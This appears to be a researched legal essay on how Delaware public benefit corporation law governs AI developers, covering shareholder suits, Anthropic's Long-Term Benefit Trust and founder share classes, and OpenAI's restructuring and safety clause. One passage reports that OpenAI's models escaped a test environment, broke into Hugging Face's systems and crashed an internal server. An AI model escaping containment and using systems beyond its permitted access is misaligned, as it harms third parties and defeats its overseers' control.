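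Section 367 restricts only suits about balancing, so a shareholder with a single share could presumably still sue directors for stealing from the company or knowingly making it break the law. No court has yet decided where to draw the line between balancing suits and other suits, and small shareholders would have an incentive to describe a complaint about balancing as something else.

### Two lawsuits about the same model

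Suppose the developer whose safety staff wanted a three-month delay, at a cost of $300 million, is a listed PBC whose charter names safe AI development as its public benefit. The charter also has a standard exculpation clause, and no director has a conflict of interest.

In one scenario, the board delays releasing a model, and a hedge fund that owns shares sues over the lost revenue. Such a *delay suit* is plausible, since OpenAI scrapped a release over security concerns in September 2026. In the other scenario, the board releases the model at once, and criminals use it to shut down several hospitals' computers. A charitable foundation that owns shares then brings a *release suit*, accusing the directors of ignoring the company's stated benefit.

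If each plaintiff owned 30,000 shares when the price was $83, each had a stake of $2.49 million. But section 367 uses the value on the day the suit is filed. If the hospital attacks halved the share price, the foundation's stake would be worth only $1.245 million, and it would need other shareholders to join it before it could sue. A three-month delay is unlikely to lower the share price that much. The rule therefore makes it harder to sue over a board's most serious mistakes.

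Both plaintiffs would also have to bring derivative suits, because the loss is the company's. If the board is disinterested, either case could end at the first step, when the plaintiff has to explain why the directors should not decide whether the company sues.

Before filing, both plaintiffs should ask for the company's records. Section 220 of the corporation statute lets a shareholder inspect certain books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, and there is no 2% minimum. Since the legislature narrowed the section in 2025, shareholders can expect mostly formal papers, such as minutes and board presentations, and should not count on getting emails. Cook twice mentioned that MPower's investors had not asked for records before suing. Plaintiffs who skip this step will now have trouble excusing a lack of evidence.

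The hedge fund inspects the company's records and finds a safety report, the $300 million estimate and minutes of a long discussion. The directors thought the risk to the public outweighed the lost revenue. The foundation finds similar records, but in its case the directors read the safety staff's request, heard that a competitor was about to launch a similar model, and decided that the benefits to customers and shareholders outweighed a risk they considered small.

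On those facts, the safe harbor should defeat both suits. Both boards were informed, and neither was conflicted. Section 365(c) prevents the foundation from arguing that directors were biased toward an early launch just because they own a lot of stock. Many sensible people would have approved either decision.

The hedge fund has another problem if it invested in a company like Anthropic, whose listing documents warn investors that the board may not resolve conflicts in shareholders' favor, according to CNA. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the documents also say the company's structure could lead to decisions at odds with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests." These warnings don't change the directors' duties, but they make it awkward for an investor to claim surprise.

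Cook's reading of the sound-judgment condition fits these cases poorly, because waste concerns exchanges and a board that holds back a model has not exchanged anything. A board that launches a model early gets revenue in return, even if the launch harms the public. A judge might have to apply the statute's own words instead and ask whether any sensible person would have approved the decision. Only an extreme decision would fail that test, such as releasing a model that the company's own staff had just shown could guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

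Suppose instead the papers show that the directors decided in ten minutes without reading the safety report. The safe harbor may no longer apply, because they were not informed. But the exculpation clause still protects them from damages unless the plaintiff can prove bad faith or disloyalty. Cook thought it conceivable that directors who "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the three interests had acted in bad faith. But he noted that section 365(c) seems to prevent a court from treating that failure as bad faith for the purposes of exculpation, unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. He did not pursue the point because MPower's directors had not raised that section.

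If Cook's tentative reading is correct, PBC directors who never try to balance competing interests will usually not have to pay damages, and a plaintiff could only ask the court for an order.

An order would be of little use in either case. A judge is very unlikely to order a company to launch a product, and the hedge fund's three months would be over long before any judgment. In the release suit, a judge might tell the board to reconsider properly, or perhaps to withdraw the model while it did so. But Cook refused to expedite the MPower case, which took almost a year to go from complaint to dismissal, even without any evidence or trial. An AI company would probably have replaced the model by then.

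Damages would be available only on unusual facts, and they would go to the company. In the delay suit, they would be about $300 million, the lost profit. In the release suit, they would be the fines, settlements and lost customers, perhaps minus what the early launch earned. If the launch earned the company more than it cost, there might be nothing to recover, however much the hospitals and their patients had suffered.

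The deference that protects a cautious board protects an informed board that is indifferent to the public about as well. A board that reads a safety report and overrules it has the same legal protection as one that follows it. This weakens the case for relying on lawsuits to hold a PBC to its mission. It also weakens an AI company's claim that its shareholders are to blame for a rushed launch, since they would almost certainly have lost a suit over the delay.

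### What could defeat a board's protection

A plaintiff's best hope is to show that a director had a conflict of interest, because a conflict removes both the safe harbor and the protection of section 365(c). Owning shares in the company is not normally a conflict, but a large bonus that depended on launching by the end of the year might be. In the delay suit, a director might have a conflict if they had a big investment in a rival that gained from the wait.

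Directors' loyalty to founders can matter as much as their financial interests. In October 2026 the Court of Chancery blocked a share restructuring at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that would have preserved its co-founders' voting control. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that the judge thought shareholders had a fair chance of showing that a special committee had tried to please the founders instead of serving the company. The court has since let Cloudflare seek an immediate review, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*, so the ruling may be reversed. Cloudflare is not a PBC, but founders also hold a lot of power at Anthropic. MPower's investors conceded that the committee in their case was independent, but a plaintiff with evidence that directors had simply done what the chief executive wanted would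 have good reason to dispute that.

A plaintiff's next best option is to prove that the directors were uninformed. Board papers that never mention the public benefit would provide the evidence that MPower's investors lacked. Gibson Dunn notes that Cook did not require minutes to cover each interest separately, and that directors would not automatically lose their protection if the minutes were silent. Still, it advises boards to keep a record of all three interests, as do Greco and Guarnera. Wachtell Lipton likewise warns that PBC status is "not a free pass." Companies can easily follow this advice by adding a paragraph to every set of minutes, but after a few years such paragraphs may be weak evidence of what the directors considered. A plaintiff would do better with something specific, such as a safety report that the chief executive received but the board never saw.

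The rulings in *Massey* and *Marchand* should still help a plaintiff who can show that the board knowingly broke a safety law or never tried to monitor serious dangers.

The safe harbor may also not apply, because it covers a director's "decision" and managers often release models without asking the board. If the directors never considered the matter, they would have to defend their supervision of the managers instead. The managers' own protection is uncertain because section 365(b) mentions only directors. A chief executive who launched a model over the safety staff's objections and told the board afterward could not simply rely on the wording that protected MPower's committee.

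## What does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust add?

Courts defer to almost any PBC board that is informed and has no conflict of interest, so what an AI company does depends mainly on who its directors are and who can replace them. In an ordinary PBC, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic's founders saw this as a gap in the PBC structure and created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to fill it.

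### Why PBC status was not enough

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it wrote that PBC status gives directors "legal latitude" to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public. Shareholders choose the directors and can remove or sue them, and many companies pay directors partly in stock, so boards have reasons to favor shareholders even when the law lets them do otherwise. Anthropic's description of the statute was more accurate than the one Daniela Amodei gave the year before, when she said the law would make the public benefit win.

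Anthropic's argument was about externalities, the same kind of damage that McRitchie complained about at Meta. Customers, employees and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, and can walk away. A patient whose hospital shuts down because criminals attacked it with an AI model has no such bargain with the model's developer. Anthropic expected AI to have larger externalities, good and bad, than earlier technologies, and thought that laws and social norms hadn't caught up. It addressed the problem partly in its charter. When Laster dismissed McRitchie's lawsuit the next year, he said companies could use their charters for this purpose.

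Anthropic designed the trust for rare decisions with extreme consequences, not to supervise ordinary business. It said that safety and commercial success mostly went together, because useful safety research requires advanced models, which take money to build. The trust could, for example, make sure that executives had an incentive to test a future model for catastrophic risks, or to protect it from theft by a foreign government, instead of rushing to be first to market.

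### The 2023 design

Anthropic wrote a first version of the trust, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee," into its investment documents in 2021, soon after the company was founded. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to redesign it with outside lawyers. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the redesigned version, which the three helped draft.

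The trustees received Class T stock, a new kind of share with very little financial value that let them elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, and finally three. The number would rise over time or as the company raised more money, and Anthropic said the trust would choose a majority of the board within four years. The gradual start gave the company time to correct mistakes. Anthropic also thought that a young company works best with few people to consult and needs more checks as its effects on society grow. Investors got one new board seat.

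The LTBT is a *purpose trust*, which serves a purpose instead of particular people. Most trusts have beneficiaries, such as a child whose grandparent leaves money for their education and who could sue if the trustees misspent it. The LTBT's purpose matches Anthropic's, so the trustees have no mandate to put safety above everything else. Morley and colleagues write that the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and a commitment to the people it affects.

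A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees, so the trust agreement gives the right to sue to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. As its drafters describe it, the agreement doesn't give the public that right, and the public can't enforce section 365 either.

Trustees cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic. The trust is meant to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization; and three leaders of charities. Trustees can ask the company for any information they reasonably need, but it can refuse some requests,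 such as those that would expose customers' confidential data or cost far more than they were worth.

The Class T stock also entitles the trust to advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The trustees can then lobby or replace their directors, but they can't stop the transaction themselves.

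Anthropic called the trust an experiment and did not want to make its mistakes permanent, so the lawyers allowed three ways to change it:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the directors.
- A large enough supermajority of shareholders could act without the trustees' consent.

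Anthropic described the last of these as a "failsafe." The required supermajority grew as the trust gained power, because the company expected to need fewer corrections and to have more at stake. Before November 2025, one version of this route required 75% of the voting power, excluding the trust's own stock, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* in Longterm Wiki, a partly automated database.

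### Who elects the board now

Anthropic changed the arrangement when it listed its shares in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the US securities regulator required before the company could sell shares to the public, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General shareholder matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
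| F | Founder LLC, which has one share | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the total vote | No |
| T | The LTBT | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The trust elects four of the seven directors. In October 2026, three of those seats belonged to Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

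That vacancy left the trust without a majority. With a full board, its four directors can outvote the other three. With one of its seats empty, the two groups would tie 3–3, and under the charter in force that October the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have broken the tie. If the trust is slow to fill a seat, it can therefore lose control of a close vote even though its legal powers haven't changed.

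Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the other three seats. Accounts differ on who chooses the third director, mainly because the rule changed with the listing. Preferred stockholders used to elect that director, Yasmin Razavi. The registration statement now gives Founder LLC 50.1% of the vote in electing every director the trust doesn't choose, so the founders decide who fills the seat. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* likewise reports that they effectively control all three seats. Outside investors no longer have a director of their own and can't swing an election "regardless of how they vote," according to the prospectus, as quoted in Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

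Founder LLC belongs to seven people: the Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. (Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't a member.) Its single share carries about 1,004 votes for every 1,000 that Class A shares carry (0.501 ÷ 0.499 ≈ 1.004), so its number of votes rises if Anthropic sells more Class A stock. The founders also own Class A shares, which they may vote however they like. They own about a tenth of the company between them, so together they can cast roughly 55% of the vote.

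Dario Amodei can't direct the 50.1% alone, because each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC and it normally takes four of the seven to decide how it votes. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, some decisions need more than four votes. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F vote generally splits in the same proportions as the Class A vote, provided enough shareholders take part.

The founders' power is supposed to end when most of them have gone. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, another 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment. Class A shareholders would then elect three directors, and the trust would continue to elect four. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would also split into three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year. At most three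 of the seven seats would then be up for election at once. Even if the trust's stock no longer existed, a hostile buyer would need two annual elections to win a majority.

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. But Narasimhan and Liddell make up a new board committee on safety and risk, which resembles the one that Fan and Nguyen proposed for AI start-ups.

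### How the trust can end

According to NPR, dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Other accounts differ. Gioino (June 2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that a supermajority of investors could dissolve it, but that was the arrangement before the listing. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the registration statement in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

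Mowshowitz's account and NPR's can both be right if employees' Class E stock counts in the second vote. Class E votes only on certain limited matters, and ending the trust could well be one of them. The second vote is probably not an ordinary shareholder vote, because Founder LLC would win that by itself with its 50.1%, and requiring it would add nothing to the founders' own consent.

On NPR's account, the new rule makes the trust much safer from outside investors. Even a group of funds that bought every Class A share on the market could not abolish it unless all seven founders agreed, so any one founder could save it. But the founders have a good deal to gain from abolishing it, because with the trust's stock gone and Class F still in place, they would presumably control the election of the whole board.

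### The same duties for every director

A director the trust elects has the same legal duties as one the founders elect. Section 365's balancing requirement applies to the whole board, with no exception for directors elected by a special class of stock. Delaware courts treat investors' nominees the same way. Venture capital funds had placed several directors on Trados's board, and Laster still judged those directors by what they owed the company and its common shareholders.

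The trust therefore has no power to make the public benefit come first. Suppose Anthropic's board had to decide on the three-month delay that would cost $300 million, and the trustees favored it. They could ask for the safety report and tell their four directors what they thought, but they could not order anyone to vote for the delay. If one of the four joined the founders' three directors in a 4–3 vote to launch, the trustees could remove that director and elect someone else.

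The new director would then have to read the report and make up their own mind. A director who simply voted as the trustees wished would invite the criticism that the judge made of Cloudflare's committee, which appeared to have tried to please the founders instead of serving the company. If the company launched the model while the trustees were still looking for a replacement, removing the old director would not have changed that decision, though it might influence the next one.

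The safe harbor would protect an informed 4–3 vote in either direction. Without the trust, the same board could have approved the same delay and had the same defense in court. The trust changes what can happen to the directors afterward. A director whom the founders or outside investors could remove has a reason to consider their reaction before voting for a costly delay. The trust's four directors don't have that reason, though they may have to worry about displeasing the trustees. The trust therefore removes much of one pressure that "the law forces us" can refer to, the threat that shareholders will vote the board out.

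The trustees' lack of a financial stake doesn't automatically extend to the directors they choose, who can own Anthropic stock like any other director.

Anthropic's 2023 announcement listed three rights that only shareholders have: electing directors, removing them and suing them. The trust has the first two. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, it holds one Class T share, which has no economic rights. Because that holding is too small to meet section 367's threshold, the trust probably can't sue by itself to enforce the balancing requirement. The trustees would need to find other shareholders willing to join them.

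The trust has more power if anyone tries to abandon the public benefit itself. Unless Anthropic's charter sets a higher threshold, Founder LLC's 50.1% would be enough for shareholders to approve that change, but the board has to approve it too, and the trust elects most of the board. As long as the trust's seats are full and its directors oppose the change, the founders can't drop PBC status without first getting rid of the trust.

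The duties would also outlast the trust. Reuters reports that if the Class T stock came to be held by someone not committed to the mission, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose." But the trustees would no longer protect them from people who wanted them to give profit more weight.

### Could the trust get rid of the chief executive?

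In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him under pressure five days later. Anthropic's investors and customers wanted to know whether its trust could cause a similar crisis. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that the company's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them all it could not. A spokesperson told TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even once it chose most of the directors.

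This was correct but rather narrow. Choosing the chief executive is the board's job, and a trust that elects four of seven directors can look for people willing to do it. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a repeat of the Altman affair was possible.

Israel had a point about the law. TIME notes that OpenAI's directors at that time had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders, whereas Anthropic's must weigh shareholders' financial interests along with others. That should make a sudden dismissal less likely, because directors would have to consider the effect on the company's value. But staff threats to leave and investor pressure did more than any legal duty to reverse Altman's firing at OpenAI, and Anthropic's directors could face both.

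### Doubts about whether the trust has any power

The longest-running criticism comes from people who want the trust to be stronger. An early Effective Altruism Forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not made the terms for doing so clear. The company had therefore not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

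Anthropic answered some of these doubts over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* also asked which milestones would give the trust more seats. An update to the LessWrong version says the trust's share would rise to two of the five seats in July 2024 and three that November. This resolved the post's concern about milestones, but not its concern about investors. A seat that the trust has the right to fill can also stay vacant, as one did in 2026.

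Another worry was the clause that lets shareholders enforce the trust, which looked like a loophole for investors. A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reports a reply from someone independent of the company, who said that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the trust's rules. That is probably right, since without the clause the trustees of a purpose trust might be accountable to no one. But the trustees are required by those rules to consider profit as well as the mission, so an investor could try to argue that trustees who ignored shareholders' returns had broken them.

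Outsiders have had trouble judging any of this because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private. It was still unpublished on 7 October 2026, when loops described the company's structure, as was a separate voting agreement that apparently binds the trust. The public charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust, and it allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust consented. loops concluded that the power to dismantle the trust had to be in the trust agreement, and noted that the voting agreement might limit whom the trustees could appoint.

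loops thought that Anthropic might publish both documents as part of the listing. The prospectus has certainly told the public more about the trust than it knew before. But Libnanews, Financial Express and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* all base their accounts of the trust's powers on the prospectus, not on the agreement. A summary is no substitute for the full text on a question such as who counts toward the vote to dissolve it. Companies normally have to file their charter and important contracts when they list, and a trust that chooses most of the board seems at least as important to investors as a supply contract.

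### Founders and employees against the trustees

Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, worries about the terms for dissolving the trust. He told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a very advanced model, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights." Both groups own a great deal of Anthropic stock, and the trustees own none.

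The requirement that all seven founders agree is a serious obstacle to this. A dispute bad enough for the trustees to replace directors would probably divide the founders too, and a single holdout could preserve the trust. The alliance would also need time to organize a shareholder vote, whereas the board could decide on a three-month delay in one meeting.

Tallarita's criticism is stronger as a point about bargaining. Trustees who know that the founders are united, and that the employees would follow them, may give way without anyone calling a vote, and the public would see no conflict. Stavros Gadinis told NPR that the agreement between the trust and the founders helped Anthropic hold back its Mythos model for several months, but that the company felt it was leading its rivals at the time. That episode doesn't show what would happen if the trustees wanted to wait and the founders did not.

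It is also possible that the founders would be more cautious than the trustees. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Recent appointments fit that description fairly well. The trustees now include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, whom Anthropic praised for his experience of economic upheaval. Such people may be very good at resisting pressure, and they can take advice on technical questions. But a trust can only make a company more careful about AI if its trustees can recognize a dangerous decision.

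### The Ben & Jerry's risk

Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, worry about the opposite problem. Their paper "AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk," which Gioino summarized in *Fortune*, is about "mission guardians," the people a company empowers to protect its mission against its investors. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can badly hurt investors, and that the reaction they provoke can end up hurting the mission too.

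When Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that chose its own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years the two sides kept their disagreements private. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, and Unilever objected.

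Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold a total of almost $1 billion in pension fund holdings. Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, cutting the company's value by at least $20 billion. In 2022 Unilever overrode the independent board and gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the board had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream businesses.

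The six-month figure probably overstates the loss the guardians caused, because Unilever's shares also dropped sharply in January 2022, when investors learned that it had tried to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business for £50 billion. But regardless of the share price, the permanent license supports Fried and Reiter's argument that guardians can bring about the result they were fighting. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where most of the directors who fired Altman soon left the board and he kept his job.

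Fried and Reiter nevertheless thought Anthropic had a better arrangement than either company. But its trustees could choose only a majority of the board, and a supermajority of investors could dissolve the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried called this a "kill switch" and, though he admitted nobody had tested it, expected the trustees to back off from anything investors really hated.

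Critics on LessWrong called the trust powerless because of the same provision that made Fried think it could work. The two sides mostly agree about what the provision does, but they disagree about whether the greater danger is investors who care too little about safety or trustees who face no consequences for their mistakes.

Anthropic's situation also resembles Ben & Jerry's less than the name of the risk suggests. Ben & Jerry's guardians could make a particular business decision themselves, and much of the cost fell on a parent company whose other products were unrelated to their mission. Anthropic's trustees can only choose directors, and those directors must consider shareholders' interests. Trustees who care about the mission also have a reason to care about the business, because a decision that ruined Anthropic would destroy its ability to influence how others build AI.

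Fried made his remarks in June 2026, before the listing changed who holds the kill switch. According to NPR, outside investors now can't use it unless all seven founders agree. A pension fund that thinks the trustees are wrecking the company has to persuade all seven or sell its shares. By Fried's reasoning, this makes Anthropic's trust, for outside investors, more like the guardians at Ben & Jerry's, although the founders hold large fortunes in Anthropic stock and would also lose money from a bad decision.

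Other founders have been slow to copy the structure. Fried and Reiter note that neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati, who both left OpenAI to start AI companies, gave mission guardians any power. Fried thinks somebody might try the structure again if Anthropic's version works for 10 or 15 years.

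## How do OpenAI's charter and xAI's exit show what a company can choose?

Anthropic kept the duties that section 365 gives directors but changed who elects the directors. OpenAI has changed its directors' duties, operating under three versions since 2015. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, began with benefit-corporation duties and dropped them about a year later.

### Mission first, by contract

OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors did not have to weigh investors' returns against the mission. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The founding certificate, quoted in *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026), describes OpenAI as "not organized for the private gain of any person."

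Donations did not bring in enough money, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm controlled by the nonprofit. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their money for the first backers, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The arm later became a limited liability company (LLC), a form whose owners can change or eliminate managers' fiduciary duties by contract. OpenAI used its operating agreement to make the duty to the mission "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit," as quoted by Not For Private Gain (2025), a group of the company's critics. The nonprofit also owned the entity that managed the LLC, so the nonprofit's directors had the final say over the business.

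Everyone who invested in OpenAI under that agreement therefore accepted in writing that profit came second.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its for-profit arm into a PBC. Money from a $6.6 billion funding round that year would become debt unless the for-profit arm converted, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. The PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

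### What the critics thought OpenAI would lose

In April 2025, AI researchers, legal scholars and three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop the plan. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that OpenAI's mission has always been to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, not to build it, and that giving up nonprofit control would betray the people the nonprofit exists to serve.

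OpenAI partly gave way on 5 May, when it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control of the new PBC. A week later, the critics replied in a second letter to the attorneys general that control would not be enough. Michael Dorff, who generally defends the PBC form, was among the signers. OpenAI (2025) defended the revised plan in a letter to California's attorney general on 15 May.

The critics' main objection was that a PBC's directors only have to balance the mission against other interests, whereas the LLC had to put it first. A director chosen by the nonprofit would have the same balancing duty as one chosen by investors. If the nonprofit fired a director for favoring profit, the replacement would have the same duty and face the same facts, and might have to make the same choice.

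The last step goes a little too far, because Section 365 hardly ever requires a board to favor profit. Directors who shared the nonprofit's views could almost always have chosen the mission. But the critics were right that OpenAI was about to give up the obligation to do so.

The critics also worried about enforcement. State attorneys general supervise nonprofits, so while the nonprofit managed the business, they indirectly supervised the business too. If the nonprofit only voted on who sat on the PBC's board, attorneys general would have much less to supervise, and only large shareholders could sue the PBC's directors over the mission. The critics asked for a charter stating that directors and officers owed their primary duty to the mission.

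### The clause on safety and security

They got part of this in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for about 20 commitments. Jennings had been reviewing it since October 2024 and wanted to keep the PBC's financial interests from diluting the safety mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

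The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes a clause in the charter of OpenAI's PBC that changed the directors' duties. On "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise," directors must "consider only the Mission," so they have to leave out shareholders' financial returns and everything else. The clause covers the board's own decisions on those issues and everything that members of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee do in that role. On all other subjects, the directors still balance the mission with the interests of stockholders and others.

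Board B dismissed shareholders' returns in its minutes. This was a legal risk at a conventional corporation and would have breached section 365(a) at an ordinary PBC. Directors who did the same at OpenAI would be following its charter.

The clause still allows directors to consider money in some ways. If OpenAI's board were deciding on the three-month delay that would cost $300 million, it could not count the $300 million as a loss to investors. But a director could argue that the company needs the money for safety research, or that waiting would let a less careful rival take the lead, because both arguments are about the mission.

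This reverses shareholder primacy on safety questions. Strine said that directors of a conventional corporation may help the public only as a means of helping shareholders, whereas OpenAI's directors, on safety questions, may pursue profit only as a means of serving the mission. But just as conventional boards can find a commercial reason for almost any generous decision, OpenAI's board could probably find a mission-related reason for many profitable ones.

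No court has ruled on whether the clause is valid. The memorandum bases it on section 141(a), which allows a charter to change how a board runs the company. A shareholder could object that section 365(a) requires PBC directors to balance three interests and that a charter may not contradict the statute. OpenAI could reasonably answer that the statute describes how directors manage the company as a whole, and that shareholders' interests still count in most of their decisions. Both attorneys general evidently thought the clause was lawful, since they insisted on it.

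### What counts as a safety question?

Not For Private Gain (2026) criticizes OpenAI for never publicly explaining how it interprets "safety and security issues." The memorandum defines the phrase only in part, as including any decision the Safety and Security Committee makes. That committee oversees safety practices in developing and releasing models, and it can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. A September 2024 board resolution describes the committee's powers more fully, but OpenAI has not published it.

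Whether to release a model that could help with cyberattacks is clearly a safety question. Lobbying against a safety law is harder to classify, and in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain regrets that the clause does not explicitly cover such lobbying. Lawyers could also disagree about whether a military contract or a cut to the safety team's budget is a safety question.

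The clause also binds the PBC's directors but not its managers, although the critics had asked for both. The omission may have mattered in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its cyber tests. These were safety decisions in the ordinary sense, but it isn't publicly known whether the board or the committee took part in them. If managers made them alone, the clause did not directly apply.

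### Who could enforce the clause?

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the most direct power. It appoints all of the PBC's directors and can replace them at any time. Its safety committee has a contractual right to approve the PBC's actions on safety, and the PBC cannot change the mission in its charter without the Foundation's written consent. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back.

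The obvious weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, the Foundation's board has 11 directors, and all but Kolter and Paul Christiano also sit on the PBC's. Christiano, who was one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's deadline for adding a second director who isn't on the PBC's board. The other nine must put the mission first in all decisions when they meet as the Foundation's board, but must balance it against profit in most decisions when they meet as the PBC's. The attorneys general require them to take annual training on the difference.

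Other shareholders have less influence. They can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12-month period. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned about 26% of the stock, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have required the votes of about 90% of the stock it did not own (66.7 ÷ 74).

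A shareholder might also sue directors who let profit influence a safety decision. If the court treated this as a balancing suit, the plaintiff would need to own 2% of OpenAI's stock, worth at least $17 billion. A plaintiff might avoid that threshold by arguing that breaking a charter rule is not a failure to balance, but nobody has tried that argument.

At OpenAI, unlike at Anthropic, the public also has someone to act for it. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, here all of humanity. The attorney general of either Delaware or California could take action against the Foundation's directors for neglecting the mission, for example if they kept PBC directors who ignored the clause. California can also take disputes over the memorandum to the superior court in San Francisco, and neither side can cancel the memorandum alone. This power over OpenAI comes from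 the nonprofit that controls it and from the agreements it signed. Latsonas goes too far in writing as if Delaware's attorney general had general oversight of PBCs.

The agreements are not permanent, though. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the PBC's mission or gives up its right to appoint directors. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but no veto. Gioino reports that Jesse Fried told *Fortune* that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask to modify the deal.

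### How Anthropic's charter differs

The two companies name similar benefits in their charters, as CNA sets out, but the rules for pursuing them are less alike.

| | OpenAI Group PBC | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety and security decisions | Directors consider only the mission | Directors balance three interests |
| Other decisions | Directors balance three interests | Directors balance three interests |
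| Who chooses directors | The Foundation appoints all of them | The trust elects four of seven; the founders effectively choose the rest |
| Who can halt a release besides the board and managers | The Foundation's safety committee | Nobody; the trust can only replace its directors |
| Public officials with a special role | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | None |

On paper, OpenAI has a stricter rule than Anthropic. Anthropic could have written the same clause into its charter, and could still add it if its board and shareholders agreed.

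OpenAI relies on the same nine people to disregard shareholders' interests when deciding safety questions and to consider those interests when deciding other matters. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company and do not run it, so they can more easily judge its directors.

### Musk v. OpenAI

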